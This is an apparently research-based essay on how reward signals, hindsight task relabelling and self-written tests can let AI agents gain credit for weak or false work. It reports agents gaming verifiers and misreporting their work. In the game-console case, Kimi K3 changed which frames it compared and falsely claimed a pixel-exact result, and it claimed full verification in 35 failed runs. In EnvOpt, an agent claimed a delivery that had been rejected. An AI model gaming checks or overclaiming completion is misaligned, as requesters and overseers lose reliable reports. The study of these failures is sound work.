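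Padding no longer improves the score if precision counts only claims that are both true and needed. Only 7 of the 30 claims in the padded report then qualify, which lowers its precision to 0.23 and its combined score to 0.33.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested a reward of this kind on medical questions. They first trained a model with the usual reward for covering the items on a checklist, or rubric, which had the opposite fault to a reward for precision. The model's coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

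Their alternative reward gives each checklist item one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. If five sentences make the same point, each earns a fifth of a unit. A grader sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. A model trained with this reward reached 32.5% coverage and 53.2% precision, and the judge preferred its answers 68.0% of the time. Adding two checklist items that demanded necessary and correct content did little, and the judge preferred the resulting answers 4.3% of the time.

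Such a reward also depends on an accurate grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two graders, one that agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of judgements and one that agreed on 92%. With the weaker grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close together with the stronger grader.

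Someone also has to produce the list. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones it supported. Preparing the lists and a model to score truthfulness took 20 hours, though developers can reuse both. Rewarding coverage and truthfulness together raised both recall, from 0.661 to 0.681, and precision, from 0.435 to 0.552.

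The model being trained can't change such a list, but the list contains only facts its original version could produce. In the contact list example, an agent that never considered that relatives might share an address would also leave that question off such a list.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead drew the required facts from outside sources and had a judge rate each for relevance and importance. They criticised an earlier approach that based the target number of facts on the typical length of models' own answers, because the right number depends on the question and the detail requested. Their approach requires a search for every question, and any facts missing from the sources will also be missing from the list of required facts.

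Some questions have too many legitimate answers for anyone to list them all. *VeriFact* (2025) gives the example of the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, and its benchmark filters out such questions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adds that a flat list of facts can't express their order or grouping. Order matters in an agent's work too, since "made a backup" and "deleted the old files" can both be true even if the agent deleted the files first.

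### From factual writing to agents

The nearest training experiment outside factual writing is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), where models read descriptions of trains and had to give a logical rule explaining why some go east. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Together with the descriptions, the rule implies the list, but the list doesn't cover new trains, so it is the weaker claim. A verifier that checks only the trains in the question accepts both.

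The researchers then trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. One verifier checked answers against the original trains, and the other renamed the trains first, so that a list of the old names would fail. With the first verifier, a gap between the model's scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the second it stayed near zero. This shows that a weak check can cause a model to learn to make weaker claims, at least in one kind of logic puzzle.

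Helff and colleagues also found the shortcut in finished models, including GPT-5-mini, which gave no shortcut answers at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Agents may therefore be more likely to choose claims that are easy to confirm as the real task gets harder, which is also when a requester most needs a reliable report.

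Some developers already check agents' claims during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describe research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. In both, part of the reward depends on whether the cited sources support each claim. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the citation reward includes an average over all the claims. A sentence that needs no citation, such as a transition or a summary, gets full marks, so twenty such sentences would raise that average from 0.70 to 0.90, as in the example above. Both systems also score reports against rubrics, which should discourage an agent from leaving out important content.

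A limited literature search found no experiment that trains agents against a checker of their work reports and measures how strong their claims become. The step from factual writing to work reports is therefore an inference. It is plausible because every command an agent runs leaves a result in the record that can confirm some claim, however unimportant. But a requester usually expects to hear whether the task is complete, and an agent that must answer that question directly has less opportunity to make weaker claims instead.

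Current agents often err in the opposite direction, as the explicit overclaims in OverclaimBench show. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, and that graders may give a lower rating to a report that admits a gap than to one that claims full coverage. If training tasks take so little effort that models always finish them, the reward can't distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks that take more effort. A reward for confirmed claims would reduce the incentive to overclaim, but unless it also measured coverage, agents could still score well by reporting less or by adding trivial true claims.

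## What happens when agents describe their own runs to make training data?

Reinforcement learning works poorly when a model earns a reward only for reaching its goal and almost never reaches it. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed a remedy called Hindsight Experience Replay. As Ding explains, the method replaces the goal of a failed attempt with the goal that the attempt actually reached. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to one point on a table, but the block stops at another. A model can still learn from the attempt as a successful example of pushing a block to the second point. Hindsight labelling is the practice of describing a finished run as if its result had been the task all along.

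When the goals are positions on a table, a program can pick the new goal and check it by measuring a distance. All positions are equally precise, so replacing one with another doesn't make the goal vaguer. Some of the new goals are still worthless, because an arm that never touches the block succeeds at leaving it where it was.

A language agent's tasks are written as sentences, and many sentences can truthfully describe the same run, some more demanding than others. The faulty contact list of 925 records satisfies "leave one record for each email address", but it also satisfies the less demanding "merge some of the duplicates" and "return a list of contacts". Whoever writes the new task decides how demanding it is, and in recent systems a model writes it.

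### How AgentHER relabels a failed run

Ding tested AgentHER, released in March 2026, on two sets of tasks. In WebArena, agents use websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. In ToolBench, they call online services directly. A deliberately weak model, GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena. AgentHER processes each failed run as follows:

1. A failure detector sorts the run into one of six types, such as incomplete work, a violated constraint or a tool error. It discards runs that contain nothing worth recovering and runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
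2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved and the facts it found, using only what the run shows.
3. A relabeller, GPT-4o-mini, turns the list into a new request that the run would satisfy. The request must sound natural, match the complexity of the original, avoid referring to it, and assert nothing that the run doesn't support.
4. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the new request alongside the run. AgentHER accepts the request if both models' confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the relabeller tries again, up to three times in all.

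If no attempt passes both models' checks, AgentHER can still keep a request that only the relabeller approved, provided the relabeller's confidence reached 80% of the threshold.

The model trains on the accepted pairs in two ways. It learns to imitate the run when given the new request. It also learns from a comparison that marks the run as a good response to the new request and a poor response to the original one.

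AgentHER accepted 71.5% of the failed runs on WebArena and 75.5% on ToolBench. Across four models and both benchmarks, adding the relabelled runs raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. Results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 WebArena tasks kept out of training show how much the descriptions contributed:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
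| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs, not relabelled | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random prompts in place of its descriptions | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without the confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| AgentHER in full | 26.5% |

Accurate descriptions helped, but training with random prompts still beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points, so part of the gain doesn't seem to depend on the descriptions being accurate.

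Three doctoral students judged whether sampled runs were correct and complete demonstrations of their new requests. On WebArena, they found 94.1% of the labels valid when the relabeller worked alone and 97.1% when the second model also had to agree. The invalid labels numbered 10 out of 169 and 4 out of 137, so chance may account for some of the rise. On ToolBench, the share of valid labels rose from 92.3% to 96.0%. The confidence threshold also discarded usable data, since the students judged 38.7% of the rejected WebArena labels valid.

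### What counts as a valid label

Ding defines a new request as valid if the run's tool outputs support every factual claim the request implies and both models are sufficiently confident that the run is a successful demonstration of it.

One published example shows how a doubtful label can meet these conditions. A user of the code-hosting service GitLab asked which of their open issues (reported problems or tasks) in a project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, applied a filter that returned the 8 updated within the last 30 days, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". AgentHER's new request was to list all the user's open issues in the project, with their labels and last update dates. The two models accepted it with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91.

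The figures suggest the run also failed the new request. That request asked for every open issue, but the agent's closing message left out three of the 11. If the other 8 were recent, these three were presumably the stale ones the user wanted. Both models based their approval on the 11 issues in the tool output, so they credited the agent with information it had received but not passed on. A model trained on this pair could learn to give an incomplete list when asked for a complete one.

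Ding's other example is a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and offered vegan menus. The agent found no such restaurant. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant in the city with a vegan menu, along with its rating and opening hours. AgentHER's explanation treats the Michelin star and the Sunday hours as "satisfied vacuously" because the new request doesn't mention them. Dropping a requirement can only make such a check easier to pass, just as dropping a claim from a work report can only make the report easier to verify.

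A new task isn't necessarily weaker than the old one. Ding describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one whose price is just above the cap. Its run is a complete price comparison, which is useful in its own right. Even a weaker task does no harm by itself, because a model that learns to find a vegan-friendly restaurant has learned something correct. But if most of the new requests in the collection leave out the hardest requirement, the model gets little practice at meeting several requirements at once.

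AgentHER's data are consistent with such a drift. Incomplete work and violated constraints made up 63% of the WebArena failures, and relabelling helped most with these two types. They are also the easiest failures to turn into successes by cutting the request down to what the agent managed.

### Safeguards against trivial tasks

AgentHER's rule on complexity is an instruction to the relabeller, and no later step enforces it. The second model receives the new request and the run, but not the original request, so it can't check whether the new one is easier. Ding also withheld the original request from the doctoral students, which kept their judgement of whether each label matched its run independent. But it also means the 97.1% precision doesn't measure how demanding the labels are, and it could be 100% even if every request had lost its hardest requirement.

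Ding also compared the topics of the 2,144 accepted relabelled WebArena requests with those of the 500 requests from successful runs, using a program to group them by meaning. The relabelled requests covered 14 of 18 groups, and the requests from successful runs covered 11. Three groups, including price-range comparison and conditional retrieval, appeared only among the relabelled requests. This is evidence that the relabelled requests hadn't narrowed to a few familiar kinds of task, although a collection four times as large would tend to cover more groups anyway. The comparison doesn't measure difficulty, since a search with one condition and a search with four can both count as conditional retrieval.

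Other parts of the design offer some indirect protection. The failure detector rejected 76% of the WebArena runs in which the agent kept repeating one action, because they contained no useful result to describe. The comparison training teaches the model that the run was a poor answer to the original request, which was often harder. Removing this training lowered performance by 2.5 points.

The success rates are stronger evidence because they come from benchmark tasks that AgentHER did not write. An improvement of 8.7 points on those tasks would be surprising if the relabelled requests were mostly trivial. Ding also repeated the process, using the newly trained model to produce the next set of failures. Success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, while the acceptance rate fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then 66.0%. The falling acceptance rate suggests that the relabeller did not weaken requests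 without limit, because one that did could have found an acceptable description for almost any run. But the success rates are averages over all tasks, so the model could still have become worse at requests with many requirements.

### Changing the task during the run

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined tasks set in advance with hindsight labelling in *ANCHOR*. They began with desktop-computer runs that people had checked, and picked moments when new options appeared on screen, such as when a settings window opened. GPT-5.1 proposed new tasks from those points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried them out.

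If the agent strayed from its task, a model rewrote the task to fit. For instance, if the agent chose font size 19 when the task specified 20, the rewritten task would ask for 19. After the run, another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, summarised the whole run as a task and judged whether the final screen satisfied that summary. By the time of that judgement, the task description could have moved towards the agent's behaviour twice.

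To test the verifier, Wei and colleagues had people judge 100 runs without seeing its verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs in 87 cases (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The researchers attribute most of the 13 disagreements to minor, borderline cases. They drew the sample after verification to assess the runs the verifier had accepted, so the figure is best read as the share of accepted runs that people also accepted. It doesn't measure how many good runs the verifier rejected. People also judged each run against its final task description, so they too would count a run as correct if the agent had chosen size 19 by mistake.

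Training on ANCHOR's data still raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on the desktop benchmark OSWorld from 0.93% to 7.94%. The same model reached 5.61% after training on runs whose tasks GPT-5.1 had written from an opening screenshot. ANCHOR's runs also started from human-checked examples and went through extra filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the tasks.

### Models that write both the task and its verifier

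Other systems avoid hindsight labelling by having a model write the task before an agent attempts it, along with a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. This prevents the agent from changing the task to suit its own run, but the task may still be impossible or the program too lenient.

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, the model that writes a task must supply an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three examples of failure. The function must accept the solution, which shows that the task is feasible, and reject all three failures, which shows that it isn't trivial. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks, 47.7% passed a test of whether the verification function ran. Only 9.5% passed when the example solution also had to be accepted, and 5.2% passed the full version, which also required the failures to be rejected.

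One researcher inspected 50 attempts at simulated shop tasks from each version. Adding the example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of attempts that earned a reward without fulfilling the instruction. A lenient function accepts almost any solution, so it is more likely than a careful one to be kept. Suppose 5 of 100 functions accept everything, and the example solutions pass those 5 but only 5 of the other 95. Lenient functions would then rise from 5% of the collection to 50%. Adding the failure cases eliminated these false successes in the sample.

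Failure cases can expose only the mistakes that the model included in them. In many of the remaining tasks, an agent could also fail through no fault of its own, for example because the instruction asked it to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. Even so, training on its own attempts at these tasks raised the model's average success rate on four existing sets of tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%.

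In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) tied tasks more closely to their verifiers. They built 34 imitation Android apps and generated 7,936 tasks from the apps' contents, available actions and databases. Every success condition has to be visible in the agent's final answer or in the app's database. In one task, the agent has to search for a group called "Project Group" in a messaging app and mark it as a favourite. The verifier checks whether the table of favourites contains a record of that group.

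This method rules out tasks that the app can't support and tasks whose outcomes leave no trace the verifier can check. The published rule for the messaging task checks only that the right record exists, so an agent that marked every group as a favourite would apparently also pass.

Success on generated tasks is also weak evidence of wider ability. With equal amounts of training data, a model trained only on PhoneWorld runs completed 73.3% of PhoneWorld's test tasks but 46.6% of those in AndroidWorld, a separate benchmark. A model trained only on AndroidWorld data completed 12.5% of the PhoneWorld tasks and 56.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks. A model trained on both did best on AndroidWorld, at 71.6%, so the generated tasks were most useful when combined with other tasks. The two benchmarks differ in language and type of app, which may explain part of the gap.

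*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has one agent write tasks and another write the checks for them. An exploration agent opens files and menus on a desktop computer without changing anything, then proposes an instruction and a list of observable success conditions. Once the system accepts the proposal, it freezes the instruction and conditions and passes them to an evaluator agent, which writes the checks. The checks must run and must give the untouched starting state a score of zero. Freezing the conditions prevents the evaluator agent from replacing a requirement that is hard to check with an easier one.

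The exploration agent can still propose easy conditions. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may share blind spots, although a third agent running GPT-5.5 reviewed task quality. The zero-score rule excludes tasks that are complete before the agent starts, but not tasks that take one click. For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues used only tasks that fixed rules could check, because verifiers based on a vision model were too unreliable. They acknowledge that this limits the kinds of task available for training.

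### A false report with full marks

A verifier can check the outcome of a task correctly without checking what the agent said about it. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to build environments, tasks and verifiers for training smaller models. One task required an agent to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and accurately report the delivery status.

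In two attempts, the agent tried to send the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. In one attempt the agent apologised for the error, while in the other it claimed to have "prepared and delivered the bundle". The agent later obtained permission and delivered the clips in both attempts, and both received full reward. Codex's verifier checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state of the catalogue, but not the record of the run. The truthful report therefore earned no more reward than the false one, even though accurate reporting was part of the task.

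GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so equal rewards did nothing to make the truthful report more likely. If the false claim had helped other attempts finish sooner or more often, training could have reinforced the claim along with the successful delivery.

Huang and colleagues used Codex working alone as a baseline, and it produced this verifier. In their own system, EnvOpt, a separate agent reviews each environment together with trial runs and sends faulty environments back for repair. In one of their examples, a verifier for a file-archiving task failed to detect a forbidden extra archive until a reviewer caught the fault. Another of Codex's verifiers gave an agent a score of 0.2 for doing nothing, which OS-Helix's test of the starting state would have caught.

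Poorly chosen tasks can also make a model worse. Huang and colleagues trained three models on environments that Codex built alone, and the models' average scores fell by 1.2 to 7.0 points. With EnvOpt, they rose by 6.4 to 16.2 points. False rewards may have contributed to the decline, but so may the difficulty of Codex's tasks, many of which were too easy or too hard to teach the models anything.

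### How to measure difficulty and strength

To find out whether hindsight labelling drifts towards easy tasks, researchers would have to compare each new request with the one it replaced. Raters who see both could record which requirements the new request keeps, drops or adds. The restaurant request had five requirements, including the city and the cuisine. The new version kept three of them and added demands for the best rating and for details of the restaurant. The GitLab request lost only one requirement, but that one gave the request its purpose. A count of requirements would understate that loss, so raters would also have to judge how much of the original purpose remains.

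Difficulty needs a separate measure, because a request with few requirements can still be hard to meet. The most direct measure is a fixed model's success rate over many attempts at both the old and the new task, scored by verifiers that people have checked. An agent that does nothing would provide a baseline. A low success rate alone doesn't show that a task is demanding, since agents also fail at tasks with missing information.

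Existing measures cover only part of this. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* uses the length of the example solution, but a long solution can end in a check of one minor detail. Huang and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which a model's attempts earned different rewards, which was 21.4% for Codex's tasks and 58.5% for EnvOpt's. The other tasks may be so easy that every attempt succeeds or so hard that every attempt fails.

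Researchers could test the effect on a trained model by training two copies on the same runs. One copy would get the most demanding accurate description of each run, and the other would get a deliberately weakened but equally accurate one. Because the labels would be equally precise, any difference in the results would come from how demanding the descriptions were. The test tasks should come from people and vary in their number of requirements, because an average could hide a decline on the tasks with the most requirements.

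The same experiment could show whether weak task descriptions lead to weak work reports. Researchers would measure the precision of each copy's reports and how much of the original request the supported claims covered. They would also need to repeat the training over several rounds, using each new model to produce the next set of runs, because small losses of strength could add up.

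## Why do tests written from finished work tend to approve it?

Hindsight labelling treats whatever a run achieved as the task. An agent that writes tests after finishing a program can make a similar mistake by treating whatever the program does as what it was meant to do. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, a developer who wanted agents to write each test before the code it covers reports that they often wrote the code first.

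### Where the expected result comes from

A test compares a program's output with an expected result, which comes from the test oracle. William Howden introduced that term in 1978 in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. Running a program a thousand times is easy, but a person or tool has to determine what it should have returned each time. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

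In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often tell that a program's result is wrong even when nobody knows the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be faulty. Similarly, a finished contact list with more than 1,000 records would be wrong, since merging can't add people. Metamorphic testing builds on this kind of partial knowledge by checking how outputs relate when inputs change.

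In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed research from 1978 to 2012 and distinguished specified, derived, implicit and human oracles. The table applies each kind to the contact list from which 15 people are missing:

| Kind of oracle | Source of the expected result | Example for the contact list | Would it expose the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A precise statement of what the program should do | The requester's rule that every birth date in the original list must appear in the finished one | Yes, unless each missing person shares a birth date with someone still listed |
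| Derived | Other material about the program, such as documentation, earlier versions or past results | A second merging script, written separately, whose list should match the first | Only if the second script doesn't also merge by email address |
| Implicit | General knowledge of what counts as a failure in any program | The script must not crash | No |
| Human | A person's judgement | The club secretary, who knows which relatives share an address | Yes, if the secretary looks at those records |

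All of these oracles can mislead. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two errors a tester can make by relying on one. A miss is accepting a program that did something wrong, and a false alarm is rejecting one that behaved properly. A weak criterion leads to misses and a strict one to false alarms.

### Tests that record what a program does now

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It usually relies on a derived oracle. The tester runs the current version of the program and records the result, which later versions have to reproduce. This works well if the current version is right.

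Automatic test generators have long treated a program's current behaviour as correct. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) describes two such tools for Java, EvoSuite and Randoop, which run the program and record what it does as the expected result. Both can find crashes, and Randoop also looks for violations of general programming rules, but neither can detect when a program returns the wrong answer.

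Suppose the agent with the contact list counts 925 records in its finished list, then writes a test requiring the script to produce 925 records from the original. The test passes, but it would have passed whatever number the script produced, because the agent took the expected number from the script's own output. The pass therefore gives the requester no reason to believe that 925 is right. If someone later fixes the script, it will return the correct 940 records and the test will fail. That person must then work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

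### How models judge assertions about faulty code

A language model could do better than EvoSuite, because it can read names, comments and documentation and infer what a program is for. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis tested this by showing models code from 24 Java projects, each time with a test, and asking whether the test's assertion, the line that states the expected result, was correct. In one comparison, models saw a correct assertion with either the original code or a version with a planted fault. A model that judged by the program's purpose would give the same answer both times.

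All the models were less likely to accept the correct assertion when the code was faulty. The table shows results when the model also received the documentation and the surrounding code. A later revision of the paper added GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Correct assertions accepted, correct code | Correct assertions accepted, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
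| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on correct code and also had the largest drop. The older models' low scores also have another cause. When the researchers asked for explanations, a model sometimes said it had rejected a correct assertion as too vague to verify anything specific. That is a reasonable objection to a weak criterion, but the models were asked whether the assertion was correct.

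Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern, but descriptive names helped more. On tests written by developers, the model accepted 62.5% of correct assertions when the tests had their original names, such as one beginning with "shouldThrow", and 47.1% after the researchers replaced test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var0". The original names carried information about the developer's intention that the model couldn't get from the program's behaviour.

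### From 25% to 14%

An agent that tests its own work has to write assertions as well as judge them. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites earlier research in which models shown faulty code still wrote some tests that exposed the fault, but far fewer than when shown the correct version. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect in conversations like those a developer might have with a coding agent.

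The study took tasks from three standard collections of Python problems and had five models write ten solutions to each. For each task, it kept only the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the collection's own tests, and dropped that one too if it failed more than half, so the remaining faults were hard to find. Each model then wrote tests under two conditions. In one, the conversation already contained the request for a program and the faulty solution, presented as the model's own reply. In the other, the model started a new session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the collection's correct solution.

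Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models showed the gap, from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The description helped much less when the model could also see the code. In a related experiment, adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Giving the model only the description raised detection by 13.2 points. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that a model relies mainly on the code when it can see it.

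The gap probably comes from the results the tests expected. The number of tests and the share of the code they ran don't explain it. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 question and revise its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Tests written from the description also detected more faults than the others even though, in many cases, they reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. The other tests reached it, but their assertions often expected the same wrong answer the code gave. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results and didn't check the assertions directly.

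Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult ones. Writing the tests in a new session also can't correct a misreading that the model repeats. If the description is ambiguous, the model may base both the program and the tests on the same wrong interpretation, even if it doesn't see one while writing the other.

### Tests that protect a fault

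That study used small exercises. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis cited its result and looked for the same effect in three large Python projects, SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 past changes to these projects and planted small faults in the changed code, a technique called mutation testing. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect, so each faulty change could plausibly have gone unnoticed.

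Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the change, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
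| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, the component that searches for the best settings. As a result, the default call raised an error when it should have worked. The model wrote a test that required this error, so the test would fail as soon as someone fixed the code.

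Part of the imbalance arises because many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault fails on that code, so the generator rewrites it or throws it away. The tests in the first row of the table exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept some that were still failing after six turns, all of which an ordinary generator would have discarded. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem would remain without this rule, because every test went through the same revisions.

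The researchers also followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through the projects' later changes. Between 83% and 91% of the pairs in each project were still in place at the end of the study period. Only seven pairs ended with the fault detected, each time because later changes happened to make the faulty code raise an error. Tests written by the projects' developers would later have exposed the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

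Every version of the code the model tested contained a planted fault, so these figures don't measure how often generated tests protect faults in ordinary projects, where much of the code is right. Planted faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models might protect more faults because they would be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test, but their study tested only one small model.

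### The game console

An agent can also approve its own work when the request is precise but the agent lacks the information needed to check the result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared agents built from different models and harnesses. One of their tasks, from Terminal-Bench 4, was to design the chip for an 8-bit game console. The simulated chip's picture had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel. The agent received a test program for the console to run, but not the reference picture, so it had to find another way to check its own picture.

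The agent used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in a harness called openJiuwen. It built its own software model of the console and compared the picture this produced with the one from its chip design. Weyuker calls this kind of check a pseudo-oracle, a second program that takes the same input so that a tester can compare the two outputs. A pseudo-oracle is most useful when someone else writes it, but here the agent wrote both programs.

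At first, the check helped the agent find and repair real defects, which cut the number of mismatched pixels by a factor of more than a hundred. The agent then changed the comparison instead of repairing the remaining defect, matching frame 60 from its own model against frame 40 from the chip design. The two frames were identical, and the agent took this as proof that the design was finished.

openJiuwen then asked the agent to check every requirement again before stopping. The agent spent seven more turns doing so, but it used the same comparison and again reported that the output was exact to the pixel. The benchmark's grader, which had the reference picture, found 123 of the 61,440 pixels wrong. That is only 0.2% of the picture, but the task required an exact match and gave no partial credit, so the agent scored zero.

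Kimi K3 passed the same task in another harness, DeepSeek Harness. It had to build its own check there too, but it repaired the last defect and reached zero mismatches, so having to build a check doesn't make failure inevitable. Each harness had only one run, so the different results could be due to the harness or to chance.

The false report was typical of this agent's failures. Kimi K3 in openJiuwen failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, and it ended 35 of those failed runs with a closing report. In all 35, it said it had verified every specified requirement. Even if it also said this in all 18 runs that passed, it would have been right in at most 18 of 53 cases, or 34%.

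In three of the 35 runs, the agent's own checks revealed a discrepancy. The agent blamed it on its test setup, on a problem it believed it had already fixed, or on behaviour that predated its work. Each time, the grader failed the work on the point the agent had dismissed.

Li and colleagues argue that more checking can't make up for a criterion the agent lacks. openJiuwen's request for a second check appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs they compared closely. The count of 35 comes from one model in one harness. The missing information was also a deliberate feature of the benchmark, and a requester who has a reference picture can provide it.

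### When self-testing helps

Agents do find and repair many of their own errors. Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, each pair using the same model and task in two different harnesses. The agents received a usable sign of failure 192 times. In 133 of those cases they diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair, which resolved 116 of the 133 (87%). Agents responded this way more often in successful runs (81%) than in failed ones (56%).

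Many faults can be recognised without a special oracle, because a crash or a command that never finishes is wrong under almost any reading of the request. In another task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image to the left. Its script for an image editor left out the instruction to quit, so the editor hung. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds, and the agent worked out the cause. It found that the editor had already saved the image, checked the image's size, background colour and text position, and passed the task. In a harness called PI, which sets no time limit on commands, the same mistake left the agent waiting until its 40 minutes ran out.

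The image check and the console check both compared pixels. The agent could tell from the request where the text should be in the image, but nothing it had received showed what the console's picture should look like.

Tests written by models can also outperform existing tests when the model has good information. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while human-written tests detected 17.2%. The study examined testing at the moment when developers fix a bug, and the models received relevant material from each project, while the human tests were general-purpose. The result supports using models to add tests for a known fix, but it doesn't show that an agent can find an unknown fault in work it has just finished.

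Regression tests also have a legitimate use once someone has established that the current version is right. They can protect it from later damage, though they can't show that it was right to begin with. In the 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues, models wrote assertions for correct Java code, and the assertions that passed caught slightly more planted faults than EvoSuite's in 11 of 12 comparisons.

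When work may still be wrong, the expected results in its tests need to come from outside the work. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking them from specifications, documentation or the description of the change. They also suggest that a test generator should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of rewriting the test until it passes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that a description of the intended behaviour may help only slightly, and that people still have to check the expected results.

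In the contact list example, an agent that wrote its test from the request to merge duplicates "without losing anyone" would have a reason to look for missing birth dates. If it wrote the test from the finished script instead, it would be more likely to look for repeated email addresses, and would find none.

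## How can a success criterion be tested for being too weak or too strict?

Whether a success criterion comes from the request or from the finished work, the requester can test it before relying on it by applying it to both work already known to be good and work already known to be bad. Researchers have precisely defined weakness and strictness for formal specifications.

### Programs and specifications as sets

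A formal specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output for each of those inputs. Together they divide all possible input-output pairs into allowed and forbidden ones. A program also defines a set of input-output pairs, each containing an input and the output the program returns for it.

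*SpecRL* uses these two sets to define soundness and completeness. A specification is sound for a program if it allows every pair the program produces, and complete if it allows no other pairs. Dafny is a language in which programmers write a program and its specification side by side. Its verifier proves only soundness, so a specification consisting only of "true" always passes, because it allows every pair.

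One example in *SpecRL* is a program that returns the largest number in an array (a list of numbers), or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty array and states that the result is at least as large as every element. A stronger one drops that precondition and adds that the result for a non-empty array must be one of its elements. The program satisfies both, so both pass the verifier. To tell them apart, the researchers pair inputs with outputs that the program never returns:

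| Input | Program's output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty array | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

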